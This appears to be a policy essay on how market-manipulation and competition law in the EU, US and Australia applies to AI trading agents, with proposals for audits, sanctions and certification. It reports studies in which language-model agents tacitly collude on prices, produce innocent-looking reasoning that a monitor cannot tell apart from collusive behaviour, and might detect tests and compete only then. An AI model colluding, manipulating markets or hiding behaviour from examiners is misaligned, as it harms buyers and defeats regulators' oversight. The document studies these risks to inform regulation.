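Section 46 of Australia's competition act applies to a firm with substantial market power whose conduct has the purpose or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. Since 2017, a regulator has been able to rely on the effect alone. The section is less suited to two irrigators who sell less water, because they raise the price without making it harder for others to compete, and might even attract other sellers. It would more naturally apply to a trader that bought all the available capacity when trade into a river zone opened, to keep competitors out.

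### Intent in American manipulation law

US commodities law offers two main ways to pursue manipulation. To prove price manipulation under the Commodity Exchange Act, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) must normally show that the trader could influence the price, that an artificial price existed, that the trader caused it, and that the trader specifically intended it. The CFTC can also use Rule 180.1, adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which covers manipulative or deceptive schemes carried out intentionally or recklessly. A trader is reckless if they depart so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe they didn't know what was happening.

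North would probably escape both. Nobody at North intended an artificial price, and openly selling 30 permits deceives no one, so the lower standard of recklessness doesn't help the case against it. If the agent had instead learned to post false orders, and North's managers saw it cancel nearly all of its large buy orders just before selling but left it running, a claim of recklessness would be plausible. A specific ban on spoofing requires an intent to cancel the order before it trades, which is again difficult to attribute to a program.

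When an agent follows a script, investigators can look for intent in its instructions. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing in the United States, used a program that placed large orders and quickly withdrew them. At his trial in 2015, its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act like a decoy. A reinforcement-learning agent may have no such instruction, only a goal of earning money.

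Courts have begun to decide whose state of mind matters when programs trade. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades made on a cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's program had filled in a default price when a fault emptied the exchange's order book. The case was a contract dispute, and it depended on whether B2C2 knew that its counterparties were making a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew, from writing the program until the trades took place, because the program was deterministic and followed the programmer's instructions. If an agent discovered a tactic its programmer had never considered, a court taking the same approach would usually find that the programmer's state of mind was innocent.

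### Effects in EU manipulation law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends much less on state of mind. Article 12 covers any transaction, order or other behaviour that gives a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or is likely to secure the price at an "abnormal or artificial" level. A trader can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. The authority generally doesn't have to prove intent to impose ordinary penalties, but a separate directive requires member states to make serious manipulation a crime when it is intentional.

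The EU's Market Abuse Regulation names "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies" among the means of placing manipulative orders. Its examples include orders that slow a trading system or make genuine orders harder to identify. It also lists trading emission allowances on the secondary market before an auction in a way that makes the auction price artificial or misleads bidders. An agent that learned any of these tactics could put its owner in breach even if no one at the company expected it.

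It is much less clear whether holding back permits from sale is also a breach. The words "any other behaviour" are broad, and a price of €60 is 50% above the competitive benchmark. But a company isn't obliged to sell its permits, and the regulation doesn't define an artificial price. Guidance on REMIT, the EU's equivalent regulation for wholesale energy, treats unjustified withholding of power-station capacity as possible manipulation. There is no equally clear rule for permits, and a company can more easily justify keeping them because it may need them later.

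The EU also regulates the software separately from the trades. Under its main securities directive, investment firms that trade by algorithm must have controls to ensure their systems can't be used for market abuse. A regulator can therefore penalise weak controls without proving that anyone wanted a false price, although it must still decide what the controls should have prevented.

### Which permits and water rights each regime covers

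| Right | Main conduct rules besides competition law | Where coverage stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU emissions allowances | Market Abuse Regulation, for spot trades, auctions and derivatives | open withholding may fall outside |
| Californian carbon permits | Commodity Exchange Act and the state's own trading rules | federal law requires intent, or recklessness with deception |
| Murray–Darling water rights | Water Act bans on manipulation and insider trading | water outside the Basin |
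| Californian water | Commodity Exchange Act, for futures on a water price index | uncertain for leases between water districts |
| Spectrum licences | auction rules on bids and communication | demand reduction without communication |

EU emissions allowances have counted as financial instruments since January 2018, which brought spot trades fully under the same rules as shares. In the United States, the CFTC writes detailed rules for futures, but its powers against fraud and manipulation also cover the underlying commodities in interstate commerce. In 2024 it used those powers against a developer of cookstove projects that had supplied false data to obtain carbon credits. California's cap-and-trade rules separately ban attempts to corner the permit market.

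Water is harder to classify. CME, the American exchange operator, launched futures on a Californian water price index in December 2020, and these clearly fall under the CFTC's jurisdiction. A lease between two neighbouring irrigation districts is a private contract for local delivery, so the CFTC would first have to argue that it was a sale of a commodity in interstate commerce. Spectrum licences have no comparable rules on market conduct, so an operator that learned to reduce its demand in an auction would face little beyond general competition law.

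### Australia's bans on water-market misconduct

Australian law treats the country's carbon credits, but not ordinary water rights, as financial products, so the financial rules on manipulation and insider trading did not cover water rights. After the ACCC's inquiry, Parliament passed the Water Amendment (Restoring Our Rivers) Act in late 2023. It added bans on both practices to the Water Act 2007 and provided for a mandatory broker code and wider trade reporting, introduced in stages. Both bans were in force by 2026. The ACCC is the main enforcer of market conduct, while the Inspector-General of Water Compliance polices the trading rules in the Basin Plan.

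Australia's ban on manipulating water markets seems to follow section 1041A of the Corporations Act, the equivalent ban for financial markets. The test under that section is whether a transaction has created or maintained an artificial price, or is likely to. In Australian civil-penalty cases, a regulator normally doesn't have to prove intention, knowledge or recklessness unless the provision requires it, so the ACCC probably wouldn't need to show that a water trader meant to distort the market.

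Purpose can still matter as evidence. In *DPP v JM* (2013), a case about share purchases that prosecutors said had kept a price up, the High Court held that a price is artificial if a trader buys or sells for the sole or dominant purpose of setting or maintaining it at a particular level. Investigators can therefore prove artificiality without calculating the right price, but this approach works poorly for a learning agent. An agent that buys a little water at a high price before its owner sells a lot has no purpose in the ordinary sense, and the owner may have had none beyond profit. The ACCC would then have to rely on the price effect.

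If North and South were irrigators selling water instead of permits, the ban on artificial transactions would probably not apply to them. The ban targets trades, but here the price rises because of trades the agents don't make. Farmers also have good reasons to keep water, including fear of a dry spring.

Insider trading depends on what a trader knows. Before the new ban, the Basin Plan already barred people who knew of certain official water announcements from trading on them before publication. An agent could break such a rule without any plan to do so. Suppose a company has confidential notice that a zone will open for trade, and its agent, which can read the file, buys water before the announcement. The company had the information, and its software traded. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Spector Photo Group* (2009) that someone who trades while holding inside information is presumed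 to have used it, subject to a defence. This presumption suits trading agents because a company usually has records of which files a program could open. Such records would also give Australian investigators more evidence than they would have in a tacit collusion case.

### Pricing software that competitors share

Companies that share a software supplier have each signed a contract with it, and the supplier may hold private data from all of them. A court can therefore examine an agreement and a flow of information. For this reason, the law has developed faster for shared software than for agents that learn separately.

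The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a rental software company, in August 2024, alleging that landlords had given it private data about their leases and used its recommendations to align rents. Under a proposed settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software recommends a rent. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

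The same remedy might be stricter in a water market. Rents change gradually, so year-old leases are still useful for estimating demand, but last season's water balances are a poor guide to how much each irrigator has left this season. A supplier limited to old private data would lose most of the information it needs to coordinate its clients, though it could still use any prices and balances that the authorities publish.

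The legality of shared pricing software can depend heavily on whether it passes confidential data between competitors, as *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025) shows. Guests of Las Vegas hotels sued several hotel operators that licensed the same pricing software from Cendyn. In August 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of the case. On appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and argued instead that the licences, taken together, restrained trade. The court disagreed because each hotel had separately bought a tool that helped it set prices and remained free to reject the recommendations. The guests also had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

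Australian battery owners would have a similar defence under this reasoning. Eschenbaum found that batteries with the same bidding software behaved as if they gave nearly full weight to one another's profits, but each owner could say it chose a well-known supplier for its own reasons. This finding could raise suspicion, and evidence that the supplier used one client's private data to place another's bids would greatly strengthen a case.

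California went further with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. Commercial terms include output, so the law could apply to software that recommends how many permits to sell. It also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

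North and South would still be outside the definition, because each runs its own program. If they both rented the same language model, a plaintiff could argue that they were using one method, but the prompts, data and surrounding software might differ. The model company might not know that either was trading permits. If they hired one specialist supplier that trained both agents on both companies' holdings, the arrangement would meet the statute's definition, although a plaintiff would still need to show coercion or a conspiracy.

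EU law can also reach the supplier. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped run cartels in markets where it didn't trade. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking system had sent travel agents a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that travel agents who knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Trading agents that learn independently receive no such message, so their owners have nothing comparable to distance themselves from.

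### The regulators' debate in late 2026

In autumn 2026, financial regulators were considering whether rules written for identifiable people and firms still work when software trades for them. In September, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums, starting with one on AI and "agentic finance" on 28 October. One session dealt with whether and how the agency's rules apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants. The agenda listed topics for discussion and included no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

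CFTC chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns income from cryptocurrency and spends it on groceries. He asked whether the developer should have to register, who would be responsible for the agent's actions and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He warned that agents built on similar models might trade in similar ways, but said agents could also give smaller traders and businesses risk-management tools that only institutions have had.

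CFTC chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach to overseeing AI agents in finance and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reported that he has also indicated the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice. John Lothian News described industry participants' proposals to replace manual audits with formal verification, a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires. Such a proof could establish that an agent never exceeds an order limit, but it could rule out collusion only if the specification precisely defined collusive trading.

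Two weeks after the forum, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech titled *Principals and Agents* at a workshop on quantitative finance. The Bank lists it under 11 November. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the willingness of others to take the opposite side of a trade.

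This concern goes back at least to Hall (2024), *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech about how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported Hall's warnings that deep trading agents might collude in ways that evade detection, and that heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. The warnings leave open whether collusion that nobody agreed to would be an offence for which a head of trading could be held responsible.

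Others at the Bank doubt that human supervision can fill the gap. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in *Agents of change*, a June speech at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal. She said keeping a person involved in every action was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. In November, the Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when several agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

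The CFTC and the Bank of England are mainly concerned with derivatives and financial stability, so their decisions would affect carbon futures long before they affected water or spectrum. Selig's problem of identifying the customer applies more widely. An investigator who can't tell whether two water accounts use the same program can't decide whether the case resembles *Gibson* or North and South.

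### Whether owners should answer for what their agents learn

The first argument for making owners liable is that they control their agents. North chose to deploy the agent, set its goal and kept the extra profit. North can also inspect the agent's trades and switch it off, while the buyers who lose €1,400 a quarter can do neither. Employers are already liable for much of what their staff do at work, even when they forbade it. If ignorance were a defence, a company would have good reason not to check what its agent had learned.

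Some laws, such as Australia's ban on misleading conduct, already apply without proof of intent, so a court doesn't have to decide what an algorithm intended. In 2022, Australia's Federal Court penalised the hotel comparison site Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading consumers, partly because its algorithm gave prominence to offers from booking sites that paid it more.

The main argument against strict liability is that it is fair to hold owners liable only for wrongful conduct. If managers at North and South had held back permits after watching each other's sales, without communicating, they would usually have broken no competition law. It seems odd to punish the companies because software did the same thing. Defenders of strict liability can reply that software may reach such outcomes more often and sustain them for longer, but the simulation results conflict too much to establish this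 for thin markets.

Strict liability would also penalize owners for a regulator's mistakes. If an investigator wrongly assumed that competitive sellers would offer all 100 spare permits, the expected price would be €20, and North and South would look guilty even at €40, where each is doing the best it can alone. An irrigator might face the same accusation because its agent misjudged demand or saved water for a dry month. Large companies could hire economists to contest the benchmark, but a small farm probably couldn't, and might give up a useful tool.

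Holding owners liable only for fault avoids some of these problems. North would be liable if it ignored warning signs, failed to keep records or rewarded its agent in a way that made manipulation likely. But the fault has to relate to a result the law forbids. If North's manager reads the logs, understands that both agents are holding back and leaves them running, North still has no agreement with South.

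Owner liability is therefore easiest to justify for conduct that a regulator can recognise in one trader's orders, such as false bids or trades on confidential information. If an agent has learned to compete less aggressively, ordering the owner to change it would be fairer than fining the owner for past conduct, at least the first time. A legislature would have to create that power, and the regulator would need a way to check the changed agent, perhaps through an audit.

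## Trading rules tested against agents that learn

A regulator can enforce some trading rules without knowing why an agent placed an order. For example, a registry can refuse any transfer that would take an account above 10,000 permits, whether a person, a script or a language model requested it. Other rules assume that colluding traders must contact one another or have a motive that an investigator can find, but learning agents may be able to collude without either.

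| Rule | Human behaviour it assumes | Scripted agents | Reinforcement-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding limits | a trader corners supply in its own name | works | works against one agent, not several | works against one agent, not several |
| Price floors and ceilings | traders push the price as far as they can | works | works | works, but may give agents a target |
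| Random order of access | applicants compete on speed | works | works | works if splitting applications doesn't pay |
| Hidden identities | retaliation needs a known target | fails against price matching | weak | weak |
| Publishing prices and bids | people use prices to find better deals | makes price matching easier | can speed up competition | often supports high prices |
| Bans on communication | colluders have to talk | stops coded bids | misses tacit collusion | misses tacit collusion |

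The entries on holdings, price limits and order of access follow mainly from how those rules work. Experiments with agents are more directly relevant to the other three entries.

### Limits on holdings and prices

Any trader, human or software, must build up a large position to corner a market. However, a holding limit does not stop several agents from colluding while each stays within it. North and South, the two imaginary companies whose agents learned to restrict their sales, hold only 50 permits each, so a limit of 50 would not stop their collusion.

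Another gap is that California's shared limit for companies under common ownership doesn't extend to companies with the same software supplier. If one supplier's program ran five accounts, each at a limit of 3%, it would control 15% of the permits. Eschenbaum's findings on Australian batteries are a good reason for registries to record which supplier each account uses.

A price ceiling reduces the profit from collusion without anyone having to detect it. Suppose the government offers extra permits at €50. North and South then do best by selling 35 permits each at that price, and each earns €150 a quarter more than under competition, instead of €200 more. A water authority can't easily copy this in a drought, when it has no spare water to sell. A ceiling without extra supply would leave some irrigators unable to buy at the ceiling price.

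Agents may also settle at a price ceiling. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired a language-model agent with a script that raised its price after a round with a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The agent copied the script's price, and within 21 rounds both charged the most that buyers would pay. That limit was also the monopoly price, so the result doesn't show that agents would be drawn to a ceiling set by a government.

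### Hidden names and bans on contact

Hiding bidders' names makes it harder to punish a particular rival, but an agent can respond to a price without knowing who set it. In a market with two sellers, hiding names conceals nothing from the sellers, because each has only one rival. Changing partners disrupted trained pricing agents in simulations, but anonymity doesn't change who is trading, and there are few new partners to switch to in a market with four participants.

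A ban on communication still gives regulators a clear offence to pursue when traders exchange messages or coded bids, but it does little about collusion that needs no messages. In *Institutional AI*, the firms had no direct way to communicate, yet half of the runs without rules against collusion ended in what the study classed as severe collusion.

An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its motive. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a small DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it more or less collusive. The model's profit gain index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but its written reasoning looked much the same. Another model that read this reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. The intervention was artificial, and agents openly told to collude did write differently.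 An investigator may therefore catch an owner who gives such an instruction, but can't clear an agent just because its reasoning looks innocent.

### The conflict over transparency

Small traders have the most to gain from published prices. Suppose a farmer gets an offer of A$60 per megalitre for 100 megalitres of water. If public records show that neighbours have just sold at A$90, the farmer can hold out for another A$3,000. Brokers and large investors already see many deals, so they lose less if the records are private.

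A colluding seller can see from the same records that a rival has undercut it. In the earlier example of two irrigators, one that undercuts the other gains A$225 a round until the other responds, then loses A$200 in each round of competition that follows. If the other irrigator finds out at once, two rounds of competition wipe out the gain. If the records appear late and the undercutting goes unanswered for four rounds, the gain is A$900 and takes five rounds to wipe out.

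A delay is a weaker protection than this suggests. The other irrigator may notice that its own sales have become harder. Very patient traders would also wait. If cheating goes unanswered for k rounds, collusion can last as long as

wᵏ ≥ 225/425,

where w is the weight a trader gives to profit one round later. In a weekly market with a weight of 0.999, this holds for delays of up to 12 years. Delayed publication is more likely to hinder agents that learn from recent results, because they would find it harder to connect a price war with the price cut that caused it.

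Experiments with language models support publishing less detail. When Bichler and colleagues gave agents in the standard two-seller pricing game a full record of both sellers' past prices, prices settled near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index of how far prices rose above the competitive level. Replacing the round-by-round record with a summary had a similar effect, and doing both lowered the index further. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

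Other learning programs responded in the opposite way. In a market where the cheapest seller won every customer, pairs of programs that used the rival's price became competitive within 10,000 rounds, while programs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000. The faster programs could learn about every price from each round, like the simulated auction bidders that were told the lowest bid that would have won. But 10,000 weekly rounds would take 192 years, so a water market would gain little from this faster learning unless owners trained their agents in a simulator.

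Hiding prices may not restore competition when agents have different designs. In one run, two language-model agents that could see each other's prices kept the market price at almost 36 cents, the most buyers would pay. The competitive price was 13 cents or less. When the researchers hid the rival's price from one agent, the average price fell to 26 cents. The agent that couldn't see its rival's price worked out from its own sales which high prices were safe, and it took 71% of the profit near the end.

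Bichler and colleagues suggest that trading platforms could provide delayed or summarised data. In a thin market, traders can often work out the individual figures behind a summary, just as spectrum bidders can infer a lone rival's demand from the published total. A water authority could instead wait until, say, five sellers have traded, then publish the range of prices without names or volumes. Farmers would still have a guide to a fair price, although it might be out of date in a drought. The regulator should receive the full records immediately.

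### Auditing an agent's regret

An audit could test an agent on its results, without inspecting its code or motives. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking whether an agent could have earned more by acting differently while its rivals acted as they did. The average profit it missed is called its regret.

Suppose the two sellers in the earlier market, who could charge either €1.93 or €1.47, both charged the high price in eight of ten rounds and the low price in the other two. In each high-price round, a seller earned €337 but would have earned €368 by undercutting. Switching to the low price in those eight rounds would have earned the seller €248 more, while raising the price in the other two would have lost money. Averaged over the ten rounds, the seller's regret is therefore €24.80 a round. If both had charged €1.47 throughout, regret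 would have been zero.

The calculation keeps the rival's prices fixed, so a seller can't argue that undercutting would have started a price war. Fear of retaliation might help North in an American court, but it would count against North in this audit. A large seller that uses its market power on its own would pass, because it is already doing the best it can in each round.

The auditor must estimate what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. In the original version, the agent has to try every price occasionally and record how likely it was to choose each one. The auditor then gives more weight to the results of rarely used prices. According to Hartline and colleagues, this number of rounds is enough:

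2 ln(2k²/α) × (k/ε)² × (1/m + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, m is the smallest chance of choosing any of them, ε is the margin of error as a share of the highest possible revenue, and α is the accepted risk of a wrong result. With five prices, a minimum chance of 10% each, a 10% margin of error and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 4.2 million rounds, which would take a seller that trades once a week about 80,000 years. With a minimum chance of 2%, the figure rises to about 90 million rounds.

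The formula gives a number of rounds that is always sufficient, so a real audit might need far fewer. But even a thousandth of 4.2 million rounds would take 80 years of weekly trading. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) removed the need to try every price. For untested prices, they make the least favourable assumption that fits the data. They acknowledge that the audit is still best suited to online markets with very frequent trades.

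A seller can also pass by appearing to have higher costs. In the example, each unit costs €1. If the regulator thought it might cost €1.08, undercutting would no longer seem profitable and the same record would pass. A difference of €0.08 is enough partly because the seller had only two prices to choose from. If it could have undercut by any amount, it would have to claim a cost of about €1.53.

This weakness is more serious for water. The audit assumes a constant cost, but an irrigator's cost of selling is what the water would have been worth on a crop or later in the season. That value differs between farms and changes with the weather. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are reasonable, but a small regulator could hardly do this for every farm. It would be somewhat easier for factories, whose options for cutting emissions are better known.

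The audit can also fail an honest trader whose software is bad at maximising profit. The researchers consider this acceptable because they think good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. That may be true for online shops, but rationing water over an uncertain season is a harder problem.

Some later proposals might suit thin markets better. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) examines the agents' strategies rather than their sales. It maps how each market situation leads to the next when every agent makes its preferred choice. This requires no estimate of demand or the competitive price, but the regulator would need access to the agents' strategies, and a language model has no fixed table of choices to inspect. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) suggests legal protection for algorithms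 that pass statistical tests, along with closer scrutiny of suppliers that serve several traders. Auditing one supplier would cost less than auditing all its customers, and the auditor could combine records from several river zones.

### Written instructions and enforceable sanctions

Telling an agent not to collude is easy, but it can raise prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, two copies of the small DeepSeek model charged an average of €1.67 when told to maximise profit, compared with a competitive price of €1.47. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the average rose to €1.90, yet the sellers earned less, with the profit gain index falling from 0.44 to 0.19. Adding a definition of a cartel raised the average to €2.07. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better, so the problem may be partly due to weaker models.

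*Institutional AI* compared a written ban on collusion with automatic penalties. Two language-model firms each decided how much to make of two products, and the researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market. In the third, a conventional program checked the published quantities for warning signs, such as each firm concentrating on a different product. The program could issue a warning, then fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and finally suspend it. The firms saw their status every round and could regain good standing by competing again.

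Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with sanctions. The sanctions reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models, but the written ban made it worse when both firms used GPT-5 Mini.

The sanctions are based on the idea that the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must at least equal the gain from colluding. North gains €200 a quarter from colluding. If the regulator catches it one time in ten, the penalty must be at least €2,000.

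The improvement in the study's collusion score may overstate the benefit to customers. The score measured how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, and the program penalised the same things. A firm could avoid fines by making some of both products while still restricting its total output. Profits did fall by 16%, but fines probably account for some of that.

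A small regulator could afford the checking program and wouldn't need millions of trades to use it, since the first penalty in the study took effect after about five rounds on average. Choosing thresholds that don't lead to penalties for innocent traders is difficult. Under one of the study's settings, a firm in a two-seller market could not regain good standing while either seller had more than about 77% of a product's sales. An irrigator that owns most of the spare water in a closed river zone might exceed that share without doing anything wrong. The regulator would also need legal power to fine conduct that competition law usually allows.

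Fines had little effect when another language model set them at its discretion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, this "warden" lowered the profit gain index only from 0.44 to 0.39. Its fines were generally a few per cent of profit, and the sellers may not have been able to tell how to reduce them.

### Expected damages and an extra seller

A modest penalty can work if it rises predictably with the price. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using the version of Fish and colleagues' instructions that had led to higher prices. In the price index below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

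| Remedy | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

To calculate damages, a program kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. Every round, it multiplied this total by the chance of detection, which rose with the market price, and deducted the result from the seller's profit. The agents weren't told the formula and saw only that high prices earned less. By the end, the deduction averaged less than 5% of profit.

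In practice, this remedy is closer to a tax on high prices than to court-awarded damages, which might arrive years after the overcharge. By then, an agent that judges its strategy by recent profits would no longer connect the damages to the overcharge. The formula also requires estimates of the competitive and monopoly prices. A water regulator would have to update both whenever rain or new allocations changed the market, and irrigators could dispute every estimate.

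The third seller chose random prices around the original competitive level. It also added ordinary competition, which lowered the competitive price from €1.47 to €1.38, but the two AI sellers charged even less, an average of €1.33. A government with a reserve of permits or water could try something similar by selling small lots at varying prices. It could do this without a statistical test or proof of collusion, but it would need enough stock to affect the market, and selling too cheaply might discourage irrigators from offering their own water.

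These results are suggestive at best, because each version was run only seven times and with a single model. Together, the experiments cost about $100 in model fees, so a small regulator could afford to try a proposed rule on simulated agents. Building a realistic model of its own market would cost much more.

### Certifying agents before they trade

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that reasoning agents pass behavioural tests before making market decisions. The tests would be secret and change often, so that developers couldn't train for them. Examiners would judge agents by prices and profits instead of the reasons they give, and would pair them with both competitive and collusive partners. A certificate would cover a fixed set of instructions and lapse if the owner changed them or retrained the model.

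An agent might recognise when it is being tested and compete only then. The paper compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road. It suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test, which would require access that companies renting out models may not give.

A certificate would have to cover the complete trading system, not only the model. Bichler and colleagues found that the same model could charge high or nearly competitive prices depending on the information it received, how often it made decisions and which competitors it faced. Examiners would therefore have to test many combinations of these conditions.

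The tests run in a simulator, so they don't need many real trades, but their cost would be an obstacle. WaterNSW's funding cut may delay even a random draw on the Murrumbidgee, so it could hardly maintain a secret set of tests. A national competition or financial regulator might instead issue certificates that water and permit authorities accept. Its tests would have to include limited stocks and deadlines, because an agent that competes well in a pricing game with unlimited supply might still corner permits before a surrender date.

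Keeping good records would be cheaper. Bichler and colleagues recommend logging the model version, instructions, market data, memory, recommended price and any human changes. With those records, an investigator could recreate a single suspicious week, have a rival undercut the agent, and run the agent hundreds of times to see how it responds. This would work even in a market with very few trades, as long as the supplier still had that version of the model.
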